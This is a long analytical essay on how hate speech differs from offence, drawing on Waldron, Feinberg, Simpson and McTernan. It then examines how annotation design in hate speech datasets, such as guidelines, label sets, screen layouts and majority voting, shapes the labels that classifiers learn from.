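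Jeremy Waldron uses "dignity" to mean a person's basic standing as an equal member of society, with the same rights as everyone else. He describes three ways of attacking it. One is to make false factual claims, for instance that members of a group are typically criminals. Another is to portray people as less than human, as an agitator did in the English town of Leamington Spa in the 1970s with posters that showed Black Britons as apes. The third is to put up notices that exclude people, such as "Christians only". Waldron borrows the philosopher Stephen Darwall's distinction between the respect that people earn through their merits and the respect due to everybody as a person. He asks the law to protect only the second, so citizens would not have to admire one another.

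People rely on this standing without thinking about it. In a decent society they can leave home expecting that shops will serve them and that nobody will humiliate or attack them. Waldron calls this expectation assurance and compares it to street lighting, because it benefits everyone. Unlike street lighting, it has to come from ordinary citizens, who provide it mostly by doing nothing to undermine it. The assurance is implicit, so shops do not need signs that say "Muslims Welcome", and a few hostile signs can do it a lot of damage.

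Waldron justifies hate speech laws as protecting people's equal standing, and offence plays no part in his justification. He would let the law punish someone for publishing the claim that all Muslims are terrorists, because it attacks the standing of Muslims, but not for attacking Muhammad or the Koran, however distressing the attack, because people's standing is separate from the standing of their beliefs. He also distinguishes the target's position from the bystander's. In an interview with the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, he remarks that as "a big white man" he may dislike a racist pamphlet but doesn't feel threatened by it.

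Waldron supplies the moral premise missing from Cercas Curry and colleagues' case, that some stereotypes are wrong because they deny people equal standing. A society can do that even if nobody in it complains. But his test covers fewer stereotypes than theirs. "Greeks are proud" does not deny Greeks equal standing. "Men are better leaders than women" is harder to classify, since it belittles women's claim to high office without denying that they are full citizens.

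### One poster under both accounts

According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Waldron's book begins with a Muslim man walking with his two children. They turn a corner and find a sign about Muslims and 9/11 that says, "Don't serve them, don't speak to them, and don't let them in." The children ask what it means, and he isn't sure how to answer.

Feinberg's balance gives a fairly strong case for removing the sign. The offence is intense, many people will share it, and a family on a public street has no warning that would let them avoid it. Against this, the sign probably matters a great deal to the person who put it up, and some would claim it has value as political opinion. But its author could express the same view at a meeting where listeners know what to expect, and the motive looks spiteful. The balance therefore favours moving the message off the street, but gives much less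 reason to ban it altogether.

According to Waldron, the sign warns the father that he can no longer count on ordinary treatment from his neighbours, and it shows people who share its author's hostility that they are not alone. Waldron thinks the law may forbid the sign on these grounds, regardless of how upset the family was.

So both accounts would allow the authorities to take this sign down. They diverge when the details change:

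| Change to the sign | Feinberg's balance | Waldron's test |
|---|---|---|
| Local Muslims have seen so many such signs that they barely react | Weaker case, because there is less offence | Case at least as strong |
| The sign hangs in a side street that people can easily avoid | Weaker case | Little change |
| It says politely that residents would prefer Christian neighbours | Weaker case if politeness softens the reaction | Little change |
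| It ridicules Muhammad and does not mention Muslims | A case in proportion to the offence | No case |

The side street case shows the difference between Feinberg and Waldron most clearly. Feinberg considers the offence less serious if people can avoid it by taking a detour. For Waldron, a family that has to plan its walks around hostile signs has already lost the assurance he wants to protect. The case of people who barely react is the most awkward for anyone who relies on offence to detect discrimination, because a group may take less offence the longer it has endured such treatment.

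Feinberg's approach is not always the more lenient. In the late 1970s American courts allowed a group of Nazis to march through Skokie, an Illinois suburb that was home to Holocaust survivors. Cohen-Almagor (2020), in *Taking profound offence seriously*, argues that the courts should have given more weight to the offence. Waldron uses the same march to illustrate his concern about encouraging bigots. He quotes its leader, who hoped to get fierce antisemites to "come out of the woodwork".

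### Speech as an act of ranking

Other philosophers start from what a speaker does in speaking. J. L. Austin distinguished the act a person performs in uttering a sentence, such as making a promise or giving an order, from the effects of the utterance, such as frightening a listener. Offence is one of these effects. Rae Langton argued in the 1990s that subordinating people can be an act of the same type as giving an order. When a legislator in apartheid South Africa declared that Black people could not vote, the declaration ranked them as inferior and deprived them of a right, whether or not it upset anyone. Langton was writing mainly about pornography, but her analysis also fits a hotel owner's "No blacks allowed" notice.

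The legislator and the hotel owner have authority over the people they exclude, but someone who tapes a sign to a lamp-post has none, so it is less obvious how the sign could rank anybody. Mary Kate McGowan answers that people regularly change what is acceptable in a shared activity by taking part in it, without any special authority. If a man at work jokes that his female colleagues can't do sums and everybody lets it pass, it becomes a little more acceptable in that office to treat them as incompetent. Waked (2019), in a master's thesis, also describes hate speech as setting norms. She argues that setting such a norm is harmful in itself, and considers further harm to individuals very likely but not inevitable.

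This account separates discrimination from offence more sharply than Waldron's does, because an act is distinct from a listener's reaction to it, even if the two always occur together. The account is also hard to apply to online comments. Whether a joke changes what is acceptable depends on who made it, who heard it and whether anyone objected, and an annotator who sees only the text may know none of this.

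### Simpson's doubts about the harm

Teaching slides on MIT OpenCourseWare reduce Waldron's argument to three premises: that assurances of justice are a public good, that laws may punish activities that undermine a public good, and that public hate speech undermines those assurances. Simpson's *Dignity, Harm, and Hate Speech* (2013) challenges the third premise.

Simpson first distinguishes two meanings of the claim that a sign attacks someone's dignity. It may mean that the sign expresses the view that the person is inferior, which is plainly true of the sign about Muslims. It may also mean that the sign actually lowers the person's status in society, but that doesn't follow from the first meaning. Simpson imagines a man who berates a mixed-ethnicity couple at work because he thinks such relationships should have no place in society. Where the law and most people treat the couple as equals,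 the man is mistaken about their status. Simpson raises a similar objection to the philosopher Andrew Altman's view that hate speech subordinates its targets by treating them as inferior, since treating people as inferior is not the same as making them so. McGowan's theory can answer this objection for small settings, because a joke can change how colleagues behave in one office, but on her theory the effects in many such settings must add up before anyone's place in society changes.

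Waldron's idea of assurance might close the gap, and Simpson considers two versions of it. In the first, banning hate speech gradually makes a society less prejudiced. Simpson finds this plausible but calls it speculation without evidence, and Waldron says he won't try to show that such laws reduce discrimination. In the second, hate speech immediately deprives people of their sense of security. Simpson replies that the father on his walk has reason to feel insecure because some of his neighbours despise him, and they will go on despising him after the sign comes down. He compares the father with a woman so sheltered that she never notices the prejudice around her. She feels secure but is mistaken, and telling her the truth might help her stay on her guard.

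The second version also weakens the boundary between dignity and offence. If the harm is the loss of a feeling, whether a sign is harmful depends on how people feel about it, which is what Waldron wanted to avoid. Double Aspect's *Offence and Defence* (2012), a critical commentary on Waldron's book, calls the distinction between indignity and offence important but often difficult to draw. Waldron admits that it is delicate. He says that when someone denigrates a racial group, fear, outrage, humiliation and offence come mixed together, and there is often no point in separating them.

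Insecurity can still be distinguished from offence, because it involves an expectation about what other people will do. The father may now expect the next café to turn him away, and he may be right or wrong. Someone offended by a tasteless joke need not expect anything. Waldron can therefore ask whether people have good reason to count on fair treatment, which observers can investigate without measuring anyone's distress.

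Waldron also has a partial answer to the claim that the sign only reveals existing hostility. The state cannot enforce equal treatment without help. In 1957, soldiers had to escort Black pupils into a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, and no government can provide an escort for every trip to the shops. Laws against discrimination work because most people obey them unprompted. A shopkeeper who is reluctant to serve a group learns from a "don't serve them" sign that others will refuse too, so the sign may add to the danger as well as reveal it. But this is another causal claim, and Waldron supports it mainly with anecdotes, such as a historian's report that people still spoke in subdued voices about a cross burned nearby years before. Simpson is right that the argument needs better evidence.

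However, his objection is to the case for legal bans and does not undermine the separation of hate from offence. Simpson defines hate speech as speech that conveys contempt for people because of their social identity, regardless of how it affects them. An annotator could apply that definition to the sign without knowing whether it had lowered anyone's status or upset anyone. The definition would miss kindly prejudices such as "women need to be protected", which express no contempt. The missing evidence about harm matters when deciding whether to remove a statement, which Cercas Curry and colleagues also treat as a separate decision from labelling it.

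### Offence as evidence of a wrong

Offence could still be a useful sign of discrimination even if the two are different, but how useful depends partly on what people mean when they call something offensive. *The Idea of the Obscene* (Feinberg, 1980) examines a group of similar words, including "amusing" and "disgusting". Someone who calls a book amusing normally predicts that it would amuse most people, implies that it amused them, and endorses amusement as the right reaction. But people can call something amusing without endorsing amusement, as when a moralist admits that an ethnic joke is amusing but urges people not to be amused by it. "That's offensive" can similarly be a prediction that people will take offence, a report of the speaker's own feelings, or a judgement that people ought to take offence. Perspective's toxicity score was essentially a prediction. Only a judgement that offence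 is justified has much bearing on whether a statement wronged someone.

Andrew Sneddon doubts that offence is often justified. *Offense and Offensiveness* (Sneddon 2021) describes offence as a bad feeling with a moral element and explains offensiveness in terms of what things symbolise. A later article discusses an image whose title reveals that the liquid in it is the artist's urine. Sneddon finds it unsurprising that the image offended Christians, since urinating on something is a conventional way of disrespecting it. But explaining their offence does not show that anyone wronged them. Sneddon thinks that people tend to give claims of offence more credence than they deserve, and that genuine moral problems of offence are possible but rare.

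On this view, a large number of complaints is weak evidence that a comment is discriminatory and no evidence that it is harmless. If someone says "this sign tells shops to turn Muslims away", others can check the claim by reading the sign, and Sneddon's doubts about offence are no reason to dismiss it.

Emily McTernan, a political philosopher at University College London, thinks this sort of scepticism rests on a misunderstanding of offence. Her *On Giving and Taking Offence* (2024), the handout for a lecture at Harvard, lists three mistakes people make about it: that it is a character flaw, that it belongs to a new culture that is bad for society, and that it threatens free speech. She also objects to Feinberg's bus example, because its assortment of unpleasant states leaves out the distinctive feel of being offended. On her account, people take offence when someone ignores, mistakes or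 attacks their social standing. In an interview with the Prindle Institute, she calls taking offence "standing up for your standing". Harvard Gazette's *Why are you so offended* (2024) reports her contrasting this account with the older idea of offence as disgust or annoyance.

Her argument threatens the separation because standing is also what Waldron wants to protect. If offence is a response to an affront to one's standing, then a Muslim reader's offence at the sign is evidence that the sign wronged Muslims, and an annotator told to disregard such reactions would be discarding evidence. Some philosophers have gone further and made the affront part of the definition of offensiveness. *Offensive Conduct* (1990), a doctoral dissertation at Rutgers University, defines offensive conduct as conduct that fails to show people due respect, and rejects the idea that conduct is offensive because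 it distresses them.

The best reply is that offence is evidence of a wrong but is not itself the wrong. People take offence at what they believe is an affront, and they can be mistaken. They can also be right that they have lost standing, but have had no claim to it. For example, a manager who is used to deference may take offence when a junior woman corrects his figures. He has lost some standing in the room, but nobody has discriminated against him.

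McTernan's idea of standing is also wider than Waldron's. It includes whatever people value about themselves, and she describes it as something they continually negotiate with one another. Waldron's dignity is a minimum standing that everyone has equally. If the organisers of an event introduce a professor without her title, she may suffer an affront in McTernan's sense but not in Waldron's, unless they used the men's titles. That difference in treatment would show discrimination, whereas the strength of her reaction would not.

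How far to trust offence also depends on whether rules change how readily people feel it. McTernan thinks taking offence can be valuable, and the *Taking Offence* episode of the podcast UCL Uncovering Politics discusses whether people should cultivate a readiness to do so. Simpson (2018), in *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense*, warns that regulating offensive conduct can produce more offence by encouraging people to become sensitive to it. If he is right, a website that removed whatever its users found offensive would gradually make their offence a less reliable guide to discrimination. McTernan could answer that some of the extra offence would come from people who had previously put up with real affronts. Someone would still have to read the comments to distinguish these two possibilities, because counting complaints would not be enough.

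## What annotators are asked

In hate speech research, annotators read comments and label them. Whether their labels record discrimination or offence depends largely on the question they are asked. The length of the instructions, the order of the questions and the number of screens also affect their answers.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguished descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own view, and researchers treat the spread of answers as the result, much as in an opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, annotators apply a written definition whether or not they agree with it. Röttger and colleagues don't prefer either, because someone studying what people consider hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company enforcing a content policy needs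 prescriptive ones. They object to datasets that don't commit to either approach, because nobody can tell whether a label records an opinion or the application of a rule. They could not clearly classify Davidson and colleagues' dataset as either, since its coders had a brief definition that depended partly on the writer's intent.

The distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation is separate from the one between offence and discrimination. Annotators answering "Do you think this is sexist?" give a personal opinion about discrimination, while those answering "Does this contain a swear word?" apply a rule to something close to offence. Labels for offence itself have to be descriptive, because annotators cannot use a rule to determine how offended they are. Researchers can use either approach for discrimination, and their choice makes a large difference to the labels.

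### Sixty annotators and 200 tweets

Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk and divided them into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection as hateful or not hateful. The original coders had voted half of these tweets hateful and half not, but never unanimously, because Röttger and colleagues deliberately chose tweets that had split the coders two to one. Only the instructions differed between groups:

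| Group | Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion, whatever others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines, and an instruction to disregard your own feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control | Same as the prescriptive group | A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

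The control group's definition required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group, or its members for belonging to it. The people who received this seemingly precise definition agreed with each other no more than those who reported their feelings, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which tweets they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. The same may have happened in the many datasets whose annotators had only a sentence or two to work from.

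The experiment shows that detailed guidelines can get strangers to apply one standard consistently, even to tweets that other people had disagreed about. It is less clear how much of this consistency was due to the guidelines themselves. The prescriptive group, unlike the control group, also read that the researchers wanted objective judgements and that annotators should set their own feelings aside. The guidelines probably caused most of the effect, but a fourth group with this instruction and no guidelines would have settled the question.

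The experiment does not show that the guidelines were right, because even a rule that any post with an exclamation mark is hateful would produce nearly perfect agreement. Röttger and colleagues don't claim that it does. They say that there is "no single objective truth" about what is hateful, and that prescriptive annotation encodes one of several beliefs that people could reasonably hold. They argue that writing this belief down lets outsiders read it and object to it, but they concede that guidelines never cover every case and that annotators fill the gaps with personal judgement. Cercas Curry and colleagues think there is a fact about what is hateful, so the two groups could use the same guidelines for different reasons.

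The experiment also does not show that the descriptive group disagreed about offence, because nobody in any group answered a question about being offended. Two people who disagree about whether they "feel" a tweet is hateful may differ in how much it upsets them, in whether they think it demeans a group, or in what they take "hateful" to mean. The kappa of 0.20 is consistent with all three.

Researchers have since adopted this paper's vocabulary more readily than the practices it recommends. In their 2025 survey of 135 datasets, Wang and colleagues found 13 that trained annotators before they started and 12 that tested them. In 24 cases researchers held meetings to discuss labels, but only 10 of these teams mention revising their guidelines as a result. About half of the datasets have no clear account of quality checks. Jiang and colleagues' crowdworkers had the relevant parts of the original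 guidelines and still agreed only at the level of chance, so handing out a document is not enough. Good guidelines can achieve a kappa of 0.78, but it would be a mistake to assume that level of agreement for a dataset just because it has guidelines.

### Labels that cannot overlap

Even with good guidelines, annotators cannot give the right answer if the form has no option for it. HateXplain, a widely used collection of about 20,000 posts, required each annotator to choose between "hate speech", "offensive" and "normal". Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, found that the three annotators disagreed on 950 of the 1,892 test posts. In 405 of those 950 (43%), they split only between "hate speech" and "offensive".

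HateXplain's annotators had also highlighted the words that justified their choice, so Muhumuza and colleagues could check whether people who disagreed had noticed different things. In most of the pairs who chose different labels (58%), the highlighted words overlapped by at least half, and in some they were identical. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that annotators have different thresholds for when offensive language becomes hate. That is plausible, but the form could produce the same pattern. Someone who thinks a racial slur is both hateful and offensive has to choose one label, and two people who hold this view can choose different ones.

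One proposal is to replace the labels with a graded scale of harm, for instance from 1 to 5. This might reduce disagreement between annotators, but it has the same flaw as Davidson and colleagues' three classes, since a polite stereotype and a mild insult could both get a 2.

The three-way choice is still in use. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), which sorted tweets in several languages into hate, offensive and neutral, reports a kappa of 0.50. Other recent projects ask about one label only if the other applies. Annotators for *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025) first checked a comment for pejorative terms or expressions and were asked about hate speech only if they found some, which again leaves out prejudice expressed politely.

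Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues argued in *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) that annotators should answer several narrower questions and never see the label "hate speech", because people differ in where they think it begins. In a pilot on newspaper comments, the narrower questions seemed to produce higher agreement among annotators than a yes-or-no question about hate speech. Some newer schemes at least allow labels to overlap. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), annotators can mark the same post as both hateful and constructive.

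Changing the definition of the unwanted category can also help, up to a point. In OLID, a popular collection of English tweets, any profanity counts as offensive. Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020), in *I Feel Offended, Don't Be Abusive!*, relabelled OLID's offensive tweets using a decision tree for abuse, which they defined as hurtful language that a speaker uses to insult or offend other people. Of the 4,400 offensive tweets in the training data, 1,651 (38%) were not abusive, including one to a friend that read "I miss you bitch!!"

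Caselli and colleagues measured their own agreement on 100 tweets. It was 0.61 at first and 0.86 when they relabelled the same tweets after discussing them, so the second figure reflects the discussion more than how well they would agree on new tweets. Their definition of abuse includes insults about somebody's looks or opinions, so an abusive tweet is not necessarily discriminatory. All 8,840 training tweets that OLID had marked as inoffensive also count as not abusive in the new version. The team apparently did not search these tweets for politely worded prejudice, although most of it would have been there.

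### Asking about the opinion and the wording separately

Samory and colleagues' scheme for sexism has no such gap, because annotators answer both of its questions about every text. The question about content offers four kinds of sexist opinion:

| Category | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural expectations | How women and men ought to behave | "Girls shouldn't be allowed to be commentators for football games" |
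| Stereotypes and comparisons | What women and men are supposedly like | "Men are better leaders than women" |
| Endorsement of inequality | Accepting that inequality exists and defending it | The claim that men should have priority for many jobs |
| Denial of inequality and rejection of feminism | Saying that inequality is over, or opposing feminism | A tweet calling feminism a "poison of victimhood" |

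Annotators can also answer that the text is not sexist or that they can't tell without context. The question about wording has three options: uncivil and sexist, uncivil but not sexist, and civil. A text counts as sexist if at least three of five annotators find either its content or its wording sexist.

The categories come from questionnaires that psychologists have used since the 1930s to measure attitudes to women and men. Samory and colleagues collected 941 statements from these questionnaires and kept 764 after removing duplicates and statements that were too specific. As a check, they asked crowdworkers whether each one was sexist. The majority answer matched the questionnaires' classification for 743 statements, or 97%. The 21 mismatches were mostly statements of benevolent sexism or of sexism against men.

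Sorting statements into the four categories was harder. In a test with 91 sexist statements, annotators reached a majority answer on 78. The majority agreed with the researchers on nearly all the stereotypes and behavioural expectations, but on only about half of the statements in the other two categories, which contained only 22 statements between them. Still, the scheme seems more reliable for deciding whether a text is sexist than for classifying the sexism.

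Samory and colleagues then applied the scheme to existing data. Under it, 41% of the tweets that earlier researchers had labelled as hostile sexism were sexist, and only 27% (183 of 678) of those that another team had labelled as benevolent sexism. They also collected tweets containing the phrase "call me sexist, but". They removed the phrase before labelling because, in a pilot, it had led annotators to assume that whatever followed was sexist. Even without it, 60% of these tweets were sexist under the scheme, a higher share than in either of the existing collections.

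Samory and colleagues conclude that the earlier labels were wrong. This is convincing for the hostile tweets, because many were plain abuse, like the one about Kat and the bus. It is less certain for the benevolent ones, because crowdworkers had tended to miss benevolent sexism in the questionnaire statements, and a compliment from the middle of a conversation is hard to judge on its own. Some of the 495 rejected tweets may well have been sexist in ways that three out of five people did not notice.

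The scheme shows why toxicity scores did badly on these data. They can detect sexist name-calling, but they are a poor guide to whether an opinion is sexist. Among the supposedly benevolent tweets, the sexist ones had higher toxicity scores than the others. But these sexist tweets scored lower than the *non-sexist* tweets in the hostile collection, which were merely rude. A threshold low enough to catch sexism in a friendly tone would therefore also flag a lot of ordinary abuse.

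The scheme also illustrates the limit of Röttger and colleagues' result. Its fourth category treats opposition to feminism as sexist. One tweet in this category is by a woman who refuses to join a women's strike because she is "strong" and "self sufficient". Some psychologists regard the denial of continuing discrimination as a subtle form of sexism, and the codebook follows them, but many readers would call the tweet a political opinion. Agreement among annotators does not show which view is right, particularly since workers had to label four out of five test sentences correctly to take part. People who rejected the codebook's idea of sexism were presumably more likely to fail, so the agreement partly reflects the screening test.

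Samory and colleagues used a version of kappa that assumes random annotators would choose every option equally often. It gives higher values than the usual version when one answer is much more common than the rest, so their scores of 0.62 for content and 0.82 for wording are not directly comparable with the 0.78 in the experiment on guidelines.

### One screen or two

Researchers who have defined both questions still have to decide how to lay them out for annotators. *Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the layout matters, using 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection. The study recruited 917 people in the United States and randomly assigned each of them one of five layouts. Everyone read the same definitions of hate speech and offensive language, and three people labelled each tweet in each layout.

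| Layout | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen, tick any that apply | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators labelled a quarter more tweets as hate speech in one layout than in another, though the tweets were the same. They applied each label least often when both appeared on one screen, a layout that Kern and colleagues suspect is the most common because it saves clicks. The researchers suggest that some annotators tick one box and move on, or that seeing the labels side by side makes people dwell on the difference between them. Annotators who went through all their tweets twice, once for each label,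 applied a label less often when it came second, possibly because they were tired. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, annotators labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came after the one about offensive language.

Kern and colleagues' instructions may have added to the confusion. They defined offensive language as language that is highly offensive but "does not meet the requirements of hate speech". By that definition no tweet can be both offensive language and hate speech, yet the instructions also said that some tweets are both and gave an example. An annotator who saw the two boxes on one screen could reasonably have followed either the definition or the example. Again, annotators did not have to say whether they themselves were offended.

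The team took the most common label for each tweet in each layout and compared the layouts in pairs. Agreement between layouts, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (a score similar to kappa), ranged from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech and from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language. These figures don't isolate the effect of layout, because three new annotators using the same layout would also have disagreed somewhat with the original ones, and the study didn't measure that disagreement. The differences in the overall shares of labels are better evidence of layout's effect.

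To see whether the effects carried over to classifiers, Kern and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, separately on the labels from each layout and tested every version on labels from all five. The version trained on the one-screen labels was the worst at detecting offensive language, with a balanced accuracy of 0.772, compared with 0.792 to 0.802 for the rest. For hate speech, the scores ran from 0.681 to 0.704, and the version trained on labels from annotators who answered the offensive language question first for each tweet scored lowest. These differences are small, but moderators should worry more that a team using only one layout could not detect them.

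No layout was clearly the best, and Kern and colleagues recommend using several within one project. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) later found that layout changes the share of these same tweets labelled hateful or offensive even more when language models do the labelling than when people do.

### A statute and a dinner table

*Hotter and Colder* (Friðriksdóttir, Nielsen and Einarsson, 2025) asked annotators about hate speech and social norms separately, using comments from an Icelandic blogging site. For hate speech, annotators looked for threats, defamation or denigration of people because of characteristics such as nationality, race, religion, sexual orientation or disability, a definition the researchers aligned with Article 233(a) of Iceland's penal code. In separate tasks, annotators judged whether a comment would be appropriate to strangers, to acquaintances,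 to close friends, to young children or teenagers at school, or in a speech in parliament.

This treats acceptability as dependent on the setting, which a single label for offensiveness cannot do. A crude joke may be fine among friends and unthinkable in a classroom, though it is no more discriminatory in one setting than in the other. Acceptability isn't quite the same as offence, because people can find a remark inappropriate without being upset by it. But asking about it lets annotators record their sense that a comment is out of place, so they have less reason to express it by calling the comment hateful.

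Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.61 for hate speech. For acceptability it ranged from 0.39 for parliament to 0.77 for acquaintances, with close friends at 0.44. So basing the definition of hate speech on a statute did not make it consistently easier to agree on than acceptability. The acceptability figures are uncertain, however, because only 33 to 129 comments per setting had two or more annotators, compared with 429 for hate speech.

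Two features of the project probably raised agreement. GPT-4o mini first rated about 800,000 comments on a five-point scale. For each task, people then mostly checked comments it had rated 1 or 5, so they saw few borderline cases. Annotators could also choose to see how their answers compared with the model's, although the researchers told them to rely on their own judgement.

The guidelines told annotators that their personal judgement was crucial and that there were no strictly right or wrong answers. That is a sensible instruction for the acceptability questions, such as what one can say to friends, but an odd one for the question about hate, whose definition is aligned with a criminal statute. A statute is meant to apply in the same way whoever reads it. In Röttger and colleagues' terms, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues paired a prescriptive definition with descriptive instructions.

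Another task in the corpus comes closer to identifying discriminatory statements than the hate speech label does. Under the instructions, annotators marked broad claims about whole groups of people, whether positive, negative or neutral. "Women need to be protected" would count, although it contains no threat, defamation or obvious denigration. Agreement on these generalisations was 0.64, slightly higher than for hate. The task also covers groups defined by their political views, so it would need to be restricted to protected characteristics.

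The corpus provides little evidence of how often hate and unacceptability coincide, because the tasks shared only 100 comments. The researchers otherwise gave each task its own set of comments to avoid boring the annotators. One participant complained about having to judge one aspect at a time, since a comment can be positive in sentiment and still be hate speech.

### Two questions for one comment

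A dataset that is meant to compare discrimination with offence needs both answers from the same person about the same comment. For "Men are better leaders than women", posted under an article about an election, the two questions could look like this:

| | Discrimination | Offence |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Does the writer express a prejudice or stereotype about people, or support treating them unequally, because of their sex, race, religion, disability or sexual orientation? | How offended are you by this comment? |
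| **Instruction** | Use the guidelines, even where you disagree with them. Ignore the tone, and ignore whether the comment should stay up. | Report your own reaction. There is no right answer. |
| **Answers** | Yes (and which characteristic); no; can't tell without context | 0 (not at all) to 4 (extremely) |

Neither question contains the words "hate speech", for the reason that Assimakopoulos and colleagues gave. The discrimination question needs several pages of guidelines, because the one-sentence definition helped the 2021 control group so little. They would have to specify, for example, that comparing the abilities of women and men counts as discrimination, that quoting a stereotype to reject it does not, and whether opposition to feminism does. Each question appears on its own screen, and every annotator answers both, whatever their first answer. Half of the annotators answer the discrimination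 question first and half the offence question, so that researchers can measure the effect of order instead of building it into the labels.

Suppose Anna answers "yes, sex" and rates the offence 0, because she has heard the remark too often to care. Ben answers "no" and 0, because he thinks the remark is true. Carla answers "yes, sex" and 3. If the form had asked only about offence, Anna and Ben would have outvoted Carla. With two questions, it records that Anna and Carla agree the remark discriminates but differ in how they feel about it.

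The researchers should treat the two kinds of disagreement differently. Ben's "no" conflicts with guidelines that say comparisons of ability count, so somebody should ask him about it. He may have overlooked the rule or found a gap in it, such as what to do when an annotator believes a stereotype is accurate. The offence scores of 0, 0 and 3 need no correction, and their average of 1 would not match any of the three people's responses.

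## Whose judgement counts when annotators disagree

Suppose that two more people, Dan and Ella, judge whether "Men are better leaders than women" is discriminatory, and both say no. Anna and Carla said yes and Ben said no, so there are now two yeses and three noes. The researchers have to turn these five answers into training data for a classifier. They can take the majority's answer, keep every answer, or give more weight to people with relevant experience, in this case the three women, Anna, Carla and Ella.

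| Approach | Training data for this comment |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label: not discriminatory (three votes to two) |
| Perspectivism | Five labels, each linked to the person who gave it, or the share who said yes (0.4) |
| Only women's answers count | One label: discriminatory (two votes to one) |

The result also depends on how much weight women's answers get. If they counted double, rather than being the only ones counted, the vote would tie at four each.

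### The case against the majority

Majority voting works well when annotators usually know the right answer and make unrelated mistakes. If each of five annotators is right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. But if they tend to make the same mistake about some kind of comment, so that each is right only 40% of the time, the majority can easily do worse than a single annotator.

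Annotators with similar backgrounds are likely to share blind spots. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) found that merging annotators' labels can misrepresent the views of individuals and groups. Merged labels matched white annotators' opinions better than Black annotators', because the usual pools contain few Black annotators. Annotators also disagree most often about hateful posts. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (2021) reports an average disagreement score of 0.50 among expert annotators on posts that the majority called hateful, and 0.13 on the rest.

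*Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) points out that majority labels can also be inconsistent. It uses a collection of 27,665 posts from the social network Gab, each read by at least three of 18 annotators. Suppose that eight of the 18 would call a post hateful. A vote of all 18 would reject the label, but if three of them were picked at random, a majority of the three would call the post hateful 41% of the time. Two nearly identical posts can therefore get opposite labels because different people read them.

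### Keeping every answer

Perspectivists treat differences between annotators as information. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues built a model with a separate output for each annotator. The outputs share one language model, BERT, which learns from the whole collection, but each output learns only from the posts its annotator labelled. For a new post, the model predicts how each of the 18 annotators would label it. It still takes the majority, but the result no longer depends on which three people read the post.

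The researchers tested this approach on seven tasks, one for hate speech and six for emotions such as anger and joy. It performed at least as well as a model trained on majority labels. The spread of its predictions also matched disagreement between annotators more closely than standard uncertainty measures did, so a website could use it to send the most contested comments to human moderators.

The strongest argument for perspectivism is that merging labels loses information. Anyone with the five answers about women leaders can calculate the majority's answer or the women's answer, but nobody can recover the five answers from a merged label. This argument does not assume that all five people are right, so Cercas Curry and colleagues could accept it, and they would need separate labels anyway to find a well-informed minority. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues,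 2024) defends disagreement as a valuable source of information and discusses the practical and moral problems that it leaves open.

Some perspectivists go further. *Whose Values?* (2025), a study of the values that people express on social media, argues that its labels have no single correct answer that everyone agrees on. That is plausible when the question is whether a post about a family dinner expresses tradition or kindness, but less so when the question is whether a remark is sexist. A model with a separate output for Ben, who thinks the remark about leaders is true, will learn to reproduce his prejudice accurately, and a moderator who needs one decision will still have to choose whether to count his judgement.

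### When disagreement reflects competence

Cercas Curry and colleagues use standpoint theory to explain some disagreement between annotators, citing the philosopher Sandra Harding. The theory holds that what people know depends partly on their position in society, and that those who suffer an injustice are often better placed to understand it. For example, a Black reader may recognise a coded insult that a white reader has never come across, in which case the white reader who sees nothing wrong has missed the insult rather than formed a different opinion of it.

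They recommend recruiting annotators with relevant experience, and letting annotators say when they lack the experience to judge a text. They think that when only a minority of annotators has that experience, the minority's answer should carry more weight. They also claim that no guidelines can make up for a lifetime of experience. That claim is stronger than standpoint theory requires. Its supporters usually say that people reach a standpoint by thinking critically about their social position, not automatically by belonging to a group. If so, an annotator's race or sex is only a rough guide to what that person knows.

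Cercas Curry and colleagues overstate the evidence when they say that Larimore, Kennedy and colleagues (2021) found white annotators "far less competent" than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. *Reconsidering annotator disagreement about racist language* collected ratings of 5,188 tweets from 291 people and compared white annotators with non-white ones. The two groups' ratings differed significantly on tweets about certain racially charged topics. But a difference in ratings shows a difference in competence only if there is an independent way to tell who was right, and comparing the two groups does not provide one.

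Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues describe a better example, a study of gang-related tweets. Annotators from the communities discussed in the tweets drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from how graduate students did. It is reasonable to call this a difference in competence, because a reader either knows what the slang and local references mean or doesn't.

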